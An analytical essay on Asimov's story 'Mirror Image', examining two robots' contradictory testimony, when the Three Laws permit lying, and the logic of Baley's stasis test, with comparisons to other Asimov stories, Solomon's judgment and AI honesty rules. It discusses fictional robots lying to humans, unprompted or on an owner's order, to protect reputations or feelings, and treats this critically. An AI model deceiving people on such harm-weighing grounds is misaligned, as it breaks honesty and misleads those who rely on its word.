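# Asimov's "Mirror Image": Two Robots' Conflicting Testimony under the Three Laws

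## The dispute and why ordinary evidence cannot settle it

In Isaac Asimov's short detective story "Mirror Image" (1972), two mathematicians on a starship claim the same discovery, and each accuses the other of stealing it. Each man owns a robot that witnessed the conversation in which one explained the idea to the other. Each robot supports its owner, so one of them appears to be lying. The detective, Elijah Baley, questions both robots over a television link and names the older mathematician as the thief, and the man confesses.

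### Baley, the Spacers and the Three Laws

Baley is a police detective on a future Earth whose people live crowded together in enclosed cities. His partner in two earlier cases, R. Daneel Olivaw, is a robot that looks human (the "R." before a name marks a robot). Daneel comes from the society of the Spacers, humans on other planets who live for centuries and avoid contact with people from Earth. In "Mirror Image" a Spacer captain agrees to stop at Earth only because he is desperate, and Daneel still has to promise to conduct all the negotiations so that no passenger or crew member has to enter an Earth city.

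Asimov's robots act under the Three Laws of Robotics, ranked rules that their makers build into them. He sets the Laws out at the head of the story. Slightly condensed, they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, except where an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself in existence, provided that this breaks neither the First Law nor the Second.

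None of the three mentions truthfulness, which is why a robot's word cannot close the case by itself.

The Laws were thirty years old by then. In a 1983 introduction to *The Caves of Steel* (1953), the first Baley novel, Asimov traces them to a conversation on December 23, 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*. They were discussing a story about a mind-reading robot and put into words the safeguards an engineer would build into such a machine. Asimov first listed the Laws explicitly in "Runaround", which Campbell printed in March 1942. According to the entry "Asimov, Isaac" in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Asimov gave Campbell most of the credit for the Laws and Campbell gave it to Asimov, the reverse of the quarrel in "Mirror Image".

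### How the story came to be written

*The Caves of Steel* ran as a serial in 1953, and a second Baley novel, *The Naked Sun*, followed in 1956. Asimov's publisher wanted a third to make a trilogy. He began one in the summer of 1958 but gave up after four chapters, and for the next twenty-five years readers asked him for it in letters and at conventions. "Mirror Image" was a small response to that demand. Asimov wrote it in 1971, according to *Neurobiophysics* (2020), a fan's blog post about the original printing, and it appeared in the May 1972 issue of *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*). Ben Bova was by then the editor, having taken over after Campbell died in 1971. The magazine printed the Three Laws directly under the opening blurb, presumably for readers who had forgotten them or never known them.

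Readers had asked Asimov for another book, and the short story "Mirror Image" did not satisfy them. According to a review on the crime-fiction site Criminal Element, Asimov summed up the general reaction as "Thanks, but we wanted another novel." He reprinted the story in *The Complete Robot* (1982), with a note calling it a sequel "(of sorts)" to the two earlier novels. Doubleday published the third novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, in October 1983.

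### Two accounts with the names exchanged

The starship *Eta Carina* is taking the mathematicians Alfred Barr Humboldt and Gennao Sabbat to the planet Aurora for a conference on neurobiophysics, the physics of nervous systems. Humboldt is more than 260 years old and one of the top three mathematicians in the galaxy. Sabbat is not yet fifty, very young for a Spacer, and is already the most remarkable new talent in the most difficult branches of mathematics.

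Humboldt tells the captain that shortly before boarding he thought of a possible way to analyse the brain's neural pathways from changes in how small areas of the cortex absorb microwaves. The idea was purely mathematical, and the longer he considered it, the surer he became that it would dwarf all his earlier work. He says he then discovered that Sabbat, whom he knew from professional meetings, was on board, and explained the idea to him in great detail. Sabbat agreed with the analysis completely and praised it generously. Encouraged, Humboldt wrote a summary. Two days later, as he prepared to send it to the conference's co-chairmen to establish his priority, he found Sabbat about to send off essentially the same paper.

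Sabbat tells the same story word for word, except that he had the insight and Humboldt did the praising.

The two men therefore agree that one of them explained the idea, that the other checked it, and that two nearly identical papers followed. Their agreement rules out the most comfortable explanation, that two able people working on related problems reached the same result independently. They disagree only about who explained the idea and who checked it.

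Daneel mentions the witnesses last, to Baley's exasperation. Humboldt's personal servant, a robot called R. Preston, was present at the first conversation and confirms Humboldt's account in every detail. Sabbat's servant, R. Idda, does the same for Sabbat, and the robots' testimony differs only in the names. If one robot had been older or more crudely designed, Baley might have had a reason to trust the other. But they are the same model, Daneel believes that one factory made both in the same year, and each has served its owner for twenty-two years. Baley calls this a very odd coincidence. It is plainly Asimov's contrivance, and it leaves Baley with no visible difference between the witnesses.

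### The remedies that fail

Campbell had often told Asimov that a science-fiction mystery was a contradiction in terms, because the author could always cheat the reader by inventing technology to get the detective out of trouble. Asimov wrote *The Caves of Steel* partly to show that such a mystery could be fair. "Mirror Image" takes a further precaution, in that everyone in the story knows about the technology that would solve the case, but Spacer law and manners keep Baley from using it.

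Baley first considers written records. Scholars who quarrel over priority can usually produce dated and initialled research records, and inconsistencies may expose a forged set. An experimental scientist would have such records, but Humboldt says that he worked out the essentials in his head and wrote nothing down until he drafted the paper, and Sabbat says exactly the same. The papers themselves don't help, because the thief heard the whole idea in detail from its author and was expert enough to judge it sound, so he could write it up equally well.

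Baley next suggests the psychic probe, which could show which man is lying. But both men are Fellows of the Imperial Academy, and only a jury of professional peers may try a Fellow for professional misconduct, unless he waives that right. Baley suggests asking both men to waive it. He expects the guilty man to refuse because the probe would expose him, and the innocent man to agree immediately, so nobody will have to use the probe.

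The argument is a good one when refusing harms an innocent person more than consenting, but these two men have more to lose by consenting. Accepting investigation by laymen would seriously and perhaps permanently damage a Fellow's prestige, whatever the investigation found. An innocent man who waived the right would clear himself of theft but lose his standing. If he refuses, he keeps his standing, and his rival may still give way. The guilty man has a second reason to refuse, because the probe would expose him, but the first reason is enough for either man, and both refuse. Daneel remarks that guilt or innocence is "quite subsidiary" to the question of pride.

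Let *g* be the probability that a guilty Fellow refuses and *i* the probability that an innocent one does. Baley assumes that *g* is close to 1 and *i* close to 0, but Spacer pride makes both close to 1. If Humboldt and Sabbat care about their prestige to a similar degree, the probability that both refuse is *g* × *i* whichever of them is the thief, so a double refusal cannot help identify him. Baley's test could have worked only if one man had agreed and the other had refused.

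He then proposes waiting until the conference on Aurora, where many of the men's professional peers will be present and can hold a proper trial. Daneel replies that a trial would greatly harm science and both men, since Spacers would blame even the innocent one for his part in something so distasteful. It would also disgrace the captain, who is responsible for justice on board and ought to have settled the matter quietly.

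Humboldt has offered not to press charges if Sabbat admits the theft and lets Humboldt's paper go forward. Only the two of them and the captain would ever know. Sabbat has offered Humboldt the same terms. Each man is waiting for the other to give in as the ship nears Aurora, in what Baley calls a game of "intellectual chicken".

### Why a confession would not help

The captain is almost as afraid of a confession as he is of the scandal, and with good reason. People normally give a confession great weight because it runs against the speaker's interest, and few will admit to something shameful that they have not done. But on the *Eta Carina*, an innocent man who cares more for science than for his own credit may confess to spare science the scandal. The captain would then have helped to take credit for the discovery away from the more honourable of the two men.

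The guilty man can exploit this, because his true confession can be made to look as noble as an innocent man's false one. He need only hold out until the last moment and then give way as if he were sacrificing himself. He escapes the disgrace, and suspicion falls on the man he robbed. The captain, who alone would know all this, could not tell an honest admission of guilt from an innocent man's sacrifice or a thief's imitation of one, and he does not want to spend the rest of his life wondering. His fear is reasonable, since Humboldt admits at the end that he had been counting on Sabbat to give way.

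### The robots as witnesses

With the men out of reach, Baley turns to the robots. He supposes that a good roboticist could tell which one is lying from even a superficial examination. Daneel answers that a case this important needs a qualified robopsychologist, a specialist in robots' minds, who would have the experience and authority to decide. There is none on the ship. Aurora has them, but the scandal will have broken by the time the ship arrives. Earth has them too, and Baley points out that people on Aurora will never hear about anything that happens on Earth, so the matter would stay secret. But an Earth robopsychologist would have to touch the robots, which are old and well-regarded servants, and neither owner will allow it. Both owners also refused the probe, and a prejudice they share is enough to explain both sets of refusals.

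Baley also cannot question the mathematicians. They refuse to come into the city, to receive him on the ship, or to be interrogated by an Earthman even by closed-circuit television. They will not send the robots to him either. Daneel thinks he can arrange only for Baley to speak to the robots by television.

That small concession matters because nobody has yet cross-examined the robots. The captain has only heard each one repeat its story, since Spacer custom leaves cross-examination to robopsychologists. The custom doesn't cover Baley, who is a detective, and he remarks drily that he may do the work because he is not qualified for it. While he waits for the link to the ship, he leafs through the transcripts Daneel has brought of the evidence so far and learns nothing new.

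Before Baley speaks to either robot, he checks whether one of them must be lying. Witnesses can contradict each other in good faith, and he suggests two ways that could have happened here. The conversation may have been ambiguous, so that each robot could honestly believe the idea was its own master's. Or each robot may have heard only part of the discussion, and a different part.

Daneel rules out both an ambiguous conversation and the possibility that each robot heard only part of it. Ambiguity could explain a disagreement about what the words meant, but the robots disagree about who said them. If each had heard only a part, their reports would cover different parts of the conversation, but they cover the same ground in the same way. In R. Preston's version, Humboldt sets out the idea and Sabbat praises it, and in R. Idda's, the roles are reversed.

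Two incompatible reports could in principle both be false, but everyone agrees that one of the two men brought the idea to the other, so exactly one robot has the names right. The other robot must be lying if a robot in the room would not mishear or misremember which man was speaking, an assumption neither Baley nor Daneel states. On that assumption, Daneel is right to answer yes when Baley asks whether it is "absolutely certain" that one of the robots is lying.

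## When the Three Laws permit a lie

One of the two robots is lying. Since no Law mentions truth, a false statement breaks the Laws only if it harms a human, disobeys an order or endangers the robot. Baley still assumes that robots ordinarily tell the truth, and Daneel, himself a robot, agrees.

Truthfulness could follow indirectly from the Laws. A person who asks a question usually wants a true answer, so an obedient robot will normally give one. False information also often hurts whoever relies on it. But these reasons don't always apply, because someone may order the robot to lie, or the truth may do more harm than the lie.

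### Baley's ranking of motives

Before he questions either robot, Baley ranks the reasons a robot might lie. It might lie to protect its own existence, under the Third Law. It is more likely to lie if a legitimate order requires it, under the Second, and most likely to lie to save a human life or keep a human from harm, under the First.

The ranking follows the order of the Laws, which also determines how hard it is to get the robot to tell the truth. If a robot lies to protect itself, any human can order it to tell the truth, because obedience outranks self-preservation. If it lies because its owner ordered it to, getting the truth is harder, since a new order to tell the truth only conflicts with the owner's order. If it lies to prevent harm, no order should make it tell the truth, because the Second Law does not cover orders that conflict with the First.

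Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the Laws give an owner's command no special status, so another human could countermand it. The captain of the *Eta Carina* could therefore have ordered both robots to tell the truth. Nobody in "Mirror Image" tries this, and it would probably have achieved little, because the honest robot and a robot lying to prevent harm would both have repeated their stories.

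Asimov later defined robots' default of telling the truth more precisely. In a passage from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) that Clarke quotes, a character explains that robots must prefer the truth to a falsehood when either would do about the same harm, but adds that this holds only in general. A clear enough difference in harm overrides this preference.

### Reputation as a form of harm

Nobody's life is in danger on the ship, so Baley needs an argument to bring a case of plagiarism under the First Law. It has four steps:

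1. To lose a professional reputation is to suffer harm.
2. For men like Humboldt and Sabbat the loss is nearly equivalent to loss of life, so a robot would feel almost the full urgency of the First Law.
3. Each robot has a clearer idea of the value of its own master's reputation and may honestly judge it greater than the other man's.
4. The thief's robot may therefore conclude that a lie will do less harm than the truth.

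The first step is sound, because Clarke counts damage to a person's reputation among the harms robots might cause, and R. Idda and R. Preston both tell Baley that their masters' reputations are valuable to them and important to protect.

The second step, Baley's claim that reputation is "nearly equivalent" to life, is weaker. Daneel has remarked that, by human values, destroying a great man's reputation may be worse than murdering him. But when Baley asks each robot whether its master's reputation is as important as his physical life, each answers no. Their answers don't quite refute Baley, because a robot would say no whether it ranked reputation just below life or far below it. The argument doesn't need this step anyway, since the robot is weighing one reputation against another and need not decide how either compares with a life.

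Daneel objects to the whole argument because a lie by either servant would harm the reputation of the other's master, whom the First Law also protects. This objection is stronger than Baley allows, since a lie would deprive the innocent man of both his good name and his discovery, while the truth would deprive the thief only of his good name. A robot that valued the two reputations equally would have to tell the truth, so the argument depends on its third step.

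Baley's only support for that step is that the robot knows its master better, but a robot can know a reputation well without rating it highly. After twenty-two years of service, it might know exactly how little its master still had to lose. The Laws do not favour an owner either. Clarke notes that they single out no class of humans as more deserving of protection, although he finds the stories inconsistent on this. In one story, a robot tells a human that it must protect that person before anyone else. In another, a character explains that robots "go by numbers", because judging people's talent or usefulness would take so long that the robot could not act. Going by numbers does not settle this case, because there is one mathematician on each side.

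The robots' own answers are the best evidence that a robot could lie to protect its master's reputation. When Baley asks whether the master's reputation matters as much as another person's, each robot hesitates, then says that such cases must be decided on their "individual merit" and that there is no general rule. Each also says it would lie if it decided that its master's reputation was more important. These answers don't show that either robot's judgement must favour its master. That judgement is an estimate, which other people can influence or use.

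### Two ways to exploit the Laws

Asimov gives no formula, but simple arithmetic shows how much a robot's testimony depends on its estimate of harm. Suppose the robot expects harm *h* if Humboldt loses his reputation and harm *s* if Sabbat loses his, and tells the truth unless the two differ by more than some margin *d*. Whatever it saw, it will credit Humboldt with the discovery if *h* − *s* is greater than *d*, and Sabbat if *s* − *h* is greater than *d*.

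If each robot rates its own master well above the other man, R. Preston will support Humboldt and R. Idda will support Sabbat, whichever man is the thief. The captain has exactly this testimony, so on Baley's premises the robots' original statements are worthless as evidence.

An owner can exploit this by ordering a lie that the robot already thinks will do less harm than the truth, so that both Laws favour lying. An order alone might fail, because a robot that expected the lie to do more harm would have to put the First Law before obedience. Baley thinks a guilty man would very likely give the order, since a robot leans towards the truth and would lie less firmly without one.

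This assumes that Laws can add to one another like forces, and other stories support this. Clarke describes how the robot in "Runaround" circles a dangerous place at the distance where a weak order to approach it balances a strong drive for self-preservation. A direct question is also unlikely to expose the thief, because both robots agree that, if they were lying, they would deny it to protect the lie.

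A questioner can change the estimate instead. Baley tells R. Idda that Sabbat, if guilty, is young enough to live the theft down and has many triumphs ahead of him, while Humboldt, if guilty, would see centuries of work forgotten and have little time to make up for it. After a long pause, R. Idda says that his evidence was a lie and that the work was Humboldt's.

Baley then gives R. Preston the opposite argument. People would excuse Humboldt's theft as the lapse of a sick old man, and his record would outweigh it, whereas Sabbat would lose centuries in which he might have achieved great things. R. Preston begins to repeat his evidence and goes into stasis, the shutdown that occurs when the Laws make conflicting demands on a robot. Baley infers Humboldt's guilt from the difference between the two robots' reactions.

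Neither speech contains any fact about who explained the idea to whom. In both, Baley starts from the men's ages, which everyone knew, but he reaches opposite conclusions about who has more to lose. Yet the first speech is enough to make R. Idda change its testimony. Baley tells Daneel at once that the confession means nothing, since the same speech would have made the robot reverse its story whether it had been lying or telling the truth.

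### Earlier robots that deceive

Asimov had written about both kinds of lie long before "Mirror Image". In "Liar!" (1941), a robot named Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing accident. Herbie tells Susan Calvin, the robopsychologist at the company that made him, that her colleague Milton Ashe loves her, and that a young woman who once visited Ashe is only his cousin. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that Alfred Lanning, the director, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Calvin learns that Herbie lied to her when Ashe says he is going to marry the visitor.

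Herbie tells these lies without being ordered to. Calvin realises that the First Law forbids harm of any kind, so a robot able to perceive hurt feelings and disappointed hopes must count them as injuries. This is the strongest support in Asimov's fiction for treating lost reputation as harm. Herbie also shows how badly a robot can weigh harm, because he spares Calvin a small pain and causes her a much greater one. When Bogert and Lanning question him together, any answer will hurt one of them, so he says nothing. Calvin finally tells him, over and over until he collapses, that he will hurt the men whether or not he answers.

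Baley would have found Herbie harder to manipulate. When the two men assure Herbie that they want his solution to a problem, he refuses to believe them, because he can see in their minds that they would feel humiliated to get it from a machine. R. Idda and R. Preston cannot read a man's mind to check what Baley tells them about his prospects.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the deception begins with an order. Clarke recounts that robots kept "rescuing" people whose work exposed them briefly to fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtained robots with a weakened First Law. These could not injure a human but did not have to prevent harm. An exasperated man tells one of them to lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among robots that look identical. The order is enough to justify the lie, even though the lie protects nobody's feelings or career, because obeying does no obvious harm to a human.

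"Galley Slave" (1957) is the closest of the three to "Mirror Image", since it too concerns a scholar's reputation. A university leases a robot called Easy to correct proofs. Simon Ninheimer, a sociologist, sues the manufacturer for $750,000, claiming that Easy rewrote parts of his book and made him look incompetent. Ninheimer had ordered the changes himself and then ordered Easy to keep silent about them. The company's owner wants Calvin to make the robot talk, but she refuses to do so if it would harm Easy.

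When Easy starts to speak in court, Ninheimer angrily accuses it of disobeying his order to stay silent, and so gives himself away. Calvin tells him afterwards that Easy was about to lie for him by claiming that it had altered the book on its own, because losing the case would have harmed him. The First Law had overridden the order, but the court would have heard a false confession. A judge who managed to cancel an owner's order could not assume that the robot's next statement would be true.

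### Would a rule of honesty help?

The obvious fix is to add a law against lying, but its effect would depend on its rank. If it ranked below the Second Law, any order to lie would override it. If it ranked between the First and Second, it would prevent lies told only to obey an order, but Herbie could still lie to spare feelings and a robot could still lie to save its master's reputation. If it ranked above the First, it would prevent all these lies, but a robot could not lie even to save a life. Clarke extended the laws to make explicit what is implicit in the stories. His additions include a law that a robot must perform the duties it was programmed for, but none of them requires honesty.

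Recent proposals often address a narrower problem, AI that passes itself off as human. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), its faculty associate Dariusz Jemielniak argued in *IEEE Spectrum* for a fourth law under which a robot or AI must not "deceive a human by impersonating a human being". He is concerned about faked images, voices and text that sway elections or cost people their savings. In *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity*, an interview with Selinger (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had earlier proposed that AI should not "counterfeit humanity" and should always identify its creators, controllers and owners.

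These rules would not cover the lie in "Mirror Image", because R. Idda and R. Preston are plainly made of metal and everyone knows whom they serve. Daneel is the only robot in the story who could pass for a human.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Its honesty section rules out many more lies than the Three Laws do. Honesty isn't quite an absolute rule, but Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". This covers even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome gift, so it would also cover Herbie's. A business that builds a product on Claude may give it another name and personality, but may not have it deceive users with false information or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. A lie told on a human's orders, like the one Baley suspects, would break the rule.

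The rule applies only to sincere assertions, so Claude may play a role or write a persuasive essay making claims it does not believe. It may also decline to answer. A machine that must not lie can therefore often protect someone by keeping quiet, which removes much of the worry about ranking honesty above preventing harm.

If robots could refuse to answer but not lie, the thief's robot in Baley's case could not have told a mirror-image story. It would have had to expose its master or stay silent while the other robot spoke, and its silence would have been suspicious unless the innocent man had ordered his robot to stay silent too.

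Anthropic also gives a reason for strictness about lying that R. Idda and R. Preston don't consider. Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The two robots weigh only their masters' reputations, not the harm to everyone else who needs to rely on a robot's word.

Still, a rule that states what a machine should do doesn't guarantee that the machine will do it. In "Galley Slave" the company's owner calls the Three Laws an "absolutely airtight" defence, and his lawyer replies that they may be airtight to a robotics engineer but not necessarily to a judge. Clarke similarly argues that a novelist can simply declare that the Laws are in every robot's brain, but an engineer building a real robot would need ways to detect faulty programming and tampering. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that training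 is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals".

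## Whether Baley's test identifies the liar

Baley bases his accusation against Humboldt on how two robots reacted to two speeches, so exactly what he said to each robot matters.

### The two interviews

Baley begins with R. Idda, the younger man's servant, and has Daneel record and transcribe the conversation. When he questions R. Preston, he keeps the transcript in front of him and asks the same questions in the same order, changing only the names. Asimov makes the robots as alike as he can, with identical voices and only a trivial detail of the chest to tell them apart. Baley also orders R. Idda to tell nobody what it has said until the captain allows it, so Humboldt has no chance to prepare R. Preston.

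The direct questions don't identify the liar, because both robots give the same answers. The robots respond differently only to the speeches about which man has more to lose. R. Idda recants, while R. Preston gets as far as "My evidence was as I-" and goes into stasis.

R. Idda's recantation does not change the odds that Sabbat is guilty, because, as Baley saw, his speech would have moved an honest R. Idda as readily as a lying one. After hearing the recantation, Daneel doubts that there is any point in questioning the other robot, but an investigator who stopped there would have blamed Sabbat.

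If R. Preston had recanted just as smoothly, each robot would have supported the other's master, restoring the mirror image. Because one robot started from the truth and the other from a lie, Baley hopes one will find the change harder. He calls such a difference a point of asymmetry, and it could show which side is lying.

### From stasis to a culprit

His inference from R. Preston's stasis has five steps:

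1. An innocent owner need do nothing, because his robot will tell the truth and support him.
2. A guilty owner depends on a lie. Robots lean towards the truth, so he will very likely order the lie to make it firmer.
3. The order adds the force of the Second Law to that of the First.
4. A robot can move from an unordered truth to a lie after some hesitation, but moving from a strongly reinforced lie to the truth may burn out pathways in its brain and cause stasis.
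5. R. Preston went into stasis, so it was leaving an ordered lie, and Humboldt is the thief.

The first step doesn't account for an innocent man ordering his robot to tell the truth. If Humboldt had been robbed of the greatest idea of his life, he could well have told R. Preston to give the captain an exact account of what it had heard. This order would strengthen the truth just as an order to lie strengthens a lie. Baley's speech would then have been pushing the robot to abandon a truth it had been ordered to tell, which should be hard by his own theory.

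Baley himself calls the second step only very likely. Both robots had just told him that a robot may lie for its master without being ordered to, if it judges that lying would prevent harm. A thief who knew this might not have ordered his robot to lie. In that case, R. Preston should have given up the lie more easily than R. Idda gave up the truth.

The third and fourth steps also have a problem. The First Law outranks any order, so once Baley had convinced R. Preston that the lie would do more harm than the truth, the order to lie should have lapsed. Stasis makes sense only if the Laws can nearly balance, as they do in "Runaround". Suppose Baley's speech makes one man's loss seem greater than the other's by *x*, a robot's preference for the truth has strength *d*, and an owner's order to lie has strength *o*.

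- If Humboldt is the thief, R. Idda leaves the truth because *x* is greater than *d*, and R. Preston freezes because *x* + *d* is about equal to *o*.
- If Sabbat is the thief, R. Idda leaves its lie because *x* + *d* is greater than *o*, and R. Preston freezes because *x* is about equal to *d*.

Both accounts fit what happened. Choosing between them would require measurements of *x*, *d* and *o*, which Baley does not have, though a robopsychologist might.

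Also, *x* may differ between the robots. Baley matched his questions carefully, but his speeches contradict each other. He tells R. Idda that one crime would erase centuries of achievement, and he tells R. Preston that the same centuries would outweigh the crime. Perhaps R. Idda found its speech plainly convincing, while R. Preston found the considerations in its own almost evenly balanced. The stasis would then reflect the quality of Baley's arguments, not who stole the idea.

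R. Preston's last words don't support Baley's conclusion much either. R. Idda began "My evidence was a lie", but R. Preston froze at "My evidence was as I-", which would naturally end with something like "stated it". R. Preston therefore seems to have been reaffirming its testimony. Baley describes stasis as the result of switching from a lie to the truth, yet R. Preston never began to say anything new. His account could still hold if the order made R. Preston start to repeat the lie while its new estimate of harm pushed against repeating it. But an honest robot that had started to repeat the truth under the same pressure would have used the same words.

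### Daneel's reverse reading

Daneel finds the largest gap in the test, though he mentions it only after Humboldt has confessed. He asks whether a robot might find it easy to move from a lie to the truth but difficult to move from the truth to a lie. R. Preston would then have frozen because it was honest, and Sabbat would be guilty. Baley concedes that one could argue this way. His own second step supports the objection, since a robot that leans towards the truth should find it easier to return to the truth than to leave it.

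Which robot freezes therefore depends on two unknowns, who the thief is and which change is hard:

| | Leaving a lie is hard (Baley) | Leaving the truth is hard (Daneel) |
|---|---|---|
| Humboldt is guilty | R. Preston freezes | R. Idda freezes |
| Sabbat is guilty | R. Idda freezes | R. Preston freezes |

Let *p* be the probability, before the interviews, that Humboldt is guilty, and *q* the probability that Baley's reading of robots is right. Assume that the two are independent and that one reading or the other must hold. R. Preston's stasis leaves only two of the four cases. Humboldt is guilty and Baley's reading is right, with probability *pq*, or Sabbat is guilty and Daneel's reading is right, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The odds that Humboldt is guilty are now

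*p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Take *p* = 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1 against Humboldt before anyone speaks to a robot. The result then depends on *q*:

| Probability that Baley's reading is right | Probability that Humboldt is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

If the two readings are equally plausible, the stasis adds no evidence. It strengthens Baley's case a little if his reading is moderately more plausible, but if Daneel's is much more plausible, it cancels everything Baley had against Humboldt beforehand. Baley is, as Asimov writes, "acutely aware of his lack of expertise in robotics", and he has no obvious grounds for putting *q* far from 0.5.

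### The suspicion Baley began with

When Daneel asks Baley how he chose the correct argument so quickly, Baley admits that he relied on his earlier judgement of which mathematician was probably guilty, not on the robots' behaviour. Once the robots reacted differently from each other, he "simply interpreted it" so as to blame that man.

If R. Idda had frozen and R. Preston had recanted, Baley's method would have given the same answer. He could have adopted Daneel's reading, explained that an honest robot had broken down when pushed towards a lie, and accused Humboldt just as confidently.

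A reasoner who fixes *q* in advance cannot do this. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, R. Preston's stasis raises the probability of Humboldt's guilt to 0.90, but R. Idda's would have lowered it to about 0.63. One robot's stasis can be evidence against Humboldt only if the other's would have been evidence in his favor. Baley settled on *q* after seeing which robot had frozen, so he would have counted either result against Humboldt, and the result he saw gave him no evidence.

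Baley could still reasonably suspect Humboldt. At *p* = 0.8, any value of *q* between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves Humboldt the more likely thief, whichever robot freezes. The case against Humboldt therefore depends almost entirely on Baley's basis for *p*, which is the men's ages.

Baley argues that a young man with a startling idea would naturally take it to someone he had regarded as a demigod since his student days, and would never steal from him. An old man with many honours, he says, would not consult a "whippersnapper" centuries his junior, but if he felt his powers failing, he might seize a last chance at fame and think that a beginner had no rights. Baley concludes that it was "not conceivable" for Sabbat to have stolen the idea.

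This argument's structure is better than its premises. For Humboldt to be guilty, three things must have happened: Sabbat had the idea, Sabbat took it to Humboldt, and Humboldt stole it. For Sabbat to be guilty, the same three things must have happened with the names exchanged. The odds that Humboldt is guilty are therefore the product of three ratios, one for each event. If the men were equally likely to have the idea, the younger was twice as likely to consult the elder as the reverse, and the elder was twice as likely to steal, the odds are 4 to 1 and *p* is 0.8. With ratios of 1.5 in place of 2, *p* falls to about 0.69. To reach "not conceivable", at least one of the ratios would have to be enormous.

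The circumstances of the voyage weaken the first part. Humboldt says he had the idea shortly before boarding and then discovered that Sabbat was on the ship. Daneel mentions no other mathematicians on board. An old man excited about the best idea of his career, and still days away from a conference where he could announce it, might well discuss it with the only person on board who could understand it. Sabbat also had a reputation already, so Humboldt would not have been consulting a beginner.

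Baley may also be applying an Earthman's view of age. When he first hears Humboldt's age, he starts to say something about Earth's mathematicians after thirty, and Daneel answers that Humboldt is certainly still active. Nothing Daneel reports before the confession suggests that Humboldt's powers are declining. Baley also guesses how Spacers, who live for centuries, regard a colleague of nearly fifty, and even what word they would use for him.

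The second part conflicts with what Baley has just told R. Idda. He described a theft by Sabbat as the mistake of a hot-blooded youth, and thought this plausible enough to sway a robot. Ambition also gives a young man a motive, and reverence for a great mathematician might make that mathematician's idea more tempting to steal. Humboldt had an unblemished reputation to protect, which was a reason for caution. Baley's guess that age made Humboldt reckless is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it is far from proof.

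### What Humboldt's confession proves

Baley knows that his analysis of the two men might not be enough to make the thief confess. The robot's collapse is more impressive, so he tells Daneel to have the captain confront Humboldt with it at once. Half an hour later, Daneel reports that Humboldt has confessed. Humboldt had been counting on Sabbat to yield and let him have "this one last triumph".

The accusation works as a bluff that puts more pressure on a guilty man than on an innocent one. If Humboldt had ordered R. Preston to lie, he would hear that the robot had broken down under the strain of that order and might assume the truth was about to come out. If he had not, he would know that Baley's explanation was wrong and have good reason to fight it.

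How much the confession adds depends on how likely an innocent man in Humboldt's place would be to confess. The captain had already worried that one of the mathematicians might confess falsely to spare science a scandal. Without the robots' evidence, the odds of Humboldt's guilt again start at 4 to 1. If a guilty Humboldt would confess with probability 0.6 and an innocent one with probability 0.1, the confession raises the odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If an innocent Humboldt would confess with probability 0.3, the odds rise only to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. These figures are invented, but with either pair the confession raises the odds more than the stasis did at *q* = 0.5.

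Humboldt's confession is also some evidence of his guilt because of what he admitted. The captain had feared a false confession, made as a sacrifice for science. Humboldt admitted that he had gambled on another man's decency, which is shabby and fits a thief better than a martyr. But the captain pressed only Humboldt. Nobody confronted Sabbat with the opposite reading of the same stasis, and he might also have confessed if they had.

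Asimov plainly means the reader to accept Humboldt's guilt, and nothing in the story casts doubt on it. But his guilt doesn't make Baley's theory of robots a good reason to have accused him. When Daneel raises the reverse reading, Baley replies that his own argument "proved right" because Humboldt confessed. If the only choices are the four cases in the table, this is correct. Humboldt is guilty and R. Preston froze, so abandoning a lie must be the hard step for a robot. However, Baley is now using Humboldt's guilt to support his theory of robots, after claiming to have inferred that guilt from the theory.

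### The Judgment of Solomon

A much older story also has two claimants, no usable evidence and a judge who provokes them. In the ESV Bible's *1 Kings 3:16–28*, two women claim the same living child. King Solomon calls for a sword and orders his servants to cut the boy in two and give each woman half. One woman begs Solomon to spare the boy and give him to her rival. The other says, "He shall be neither mine nor yours; divide him." Solomon gives the boy to the woman who was willing to give up her claim.

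Solomon knew before his test how he would interpret a difference between the women's responses. He expected a mother to give up her child rather than see him killed, so a plea for the boy's life pointed more readily to her than to the impostor. Baley had no comparable knowledge of what stasis would mean. His investigation most resembles Solomon's when he confronts Humboldt, because there he could at least expect a thief to be more frightened than an honest man.

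Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, points out that Solomon's test relied on the women's shortsightedness as well as their different wishes. If both had foreseen that he would change the rules, both would have offered to give up the child, and he would have learned nothing. Baley's test has the same weakness. An owner who expected it could have ordered his robot to repeat its evidence no matter what anyone told it about the men's prospects, and both owners had reason to give that order.

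Economists have asked whether a judge could announce the rules openly and still find the mother. Artemov explains why this fails if the women speak at the same time and the judge can only award the child or divide him. The true mother most wants to keep the child, but would rather lose him than have him die. The impostor also wants the child most, but would rather he die than go to her rival. Suppose that when Anna is the mother, the rules lead to her getting the child, and neither woman can gain by changing her answer. If Beth is the mother instead, Anna still likes that outcome best, and Beth, who ranked it last as the impostor, now prefers it to the child's death. Neither woman has a new reason to change her answer, so the child can go to the wrong woman.

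Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, avoid the problem by adding payments and having the women speak in turn. They assume that the mother values the child more than the impostor does. The first woman says whether the child is hers. If she says no, the second woman gets him. If she says yes, the second woman can concede, and the first gets him without paying. If the second woman claims him too, she gets him but pays a price set between the two women's valuations, and the first pays a small fine.

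Suppose the child is worth 100 to the mother and 40 to the impostor, the price is 70 and the fine is 5. If the impostor speaks first, she gives up her claim because she knows the mother would pay 70, leaving her with only the fine. If the mother speaks first, she claims the child, and the impostor won't pay 70 because the child is worth only 40 to her. The mother gets her child either way, and nobody pays anything. This scheme works because the women think ahead, which would ruin Solomon's trick.

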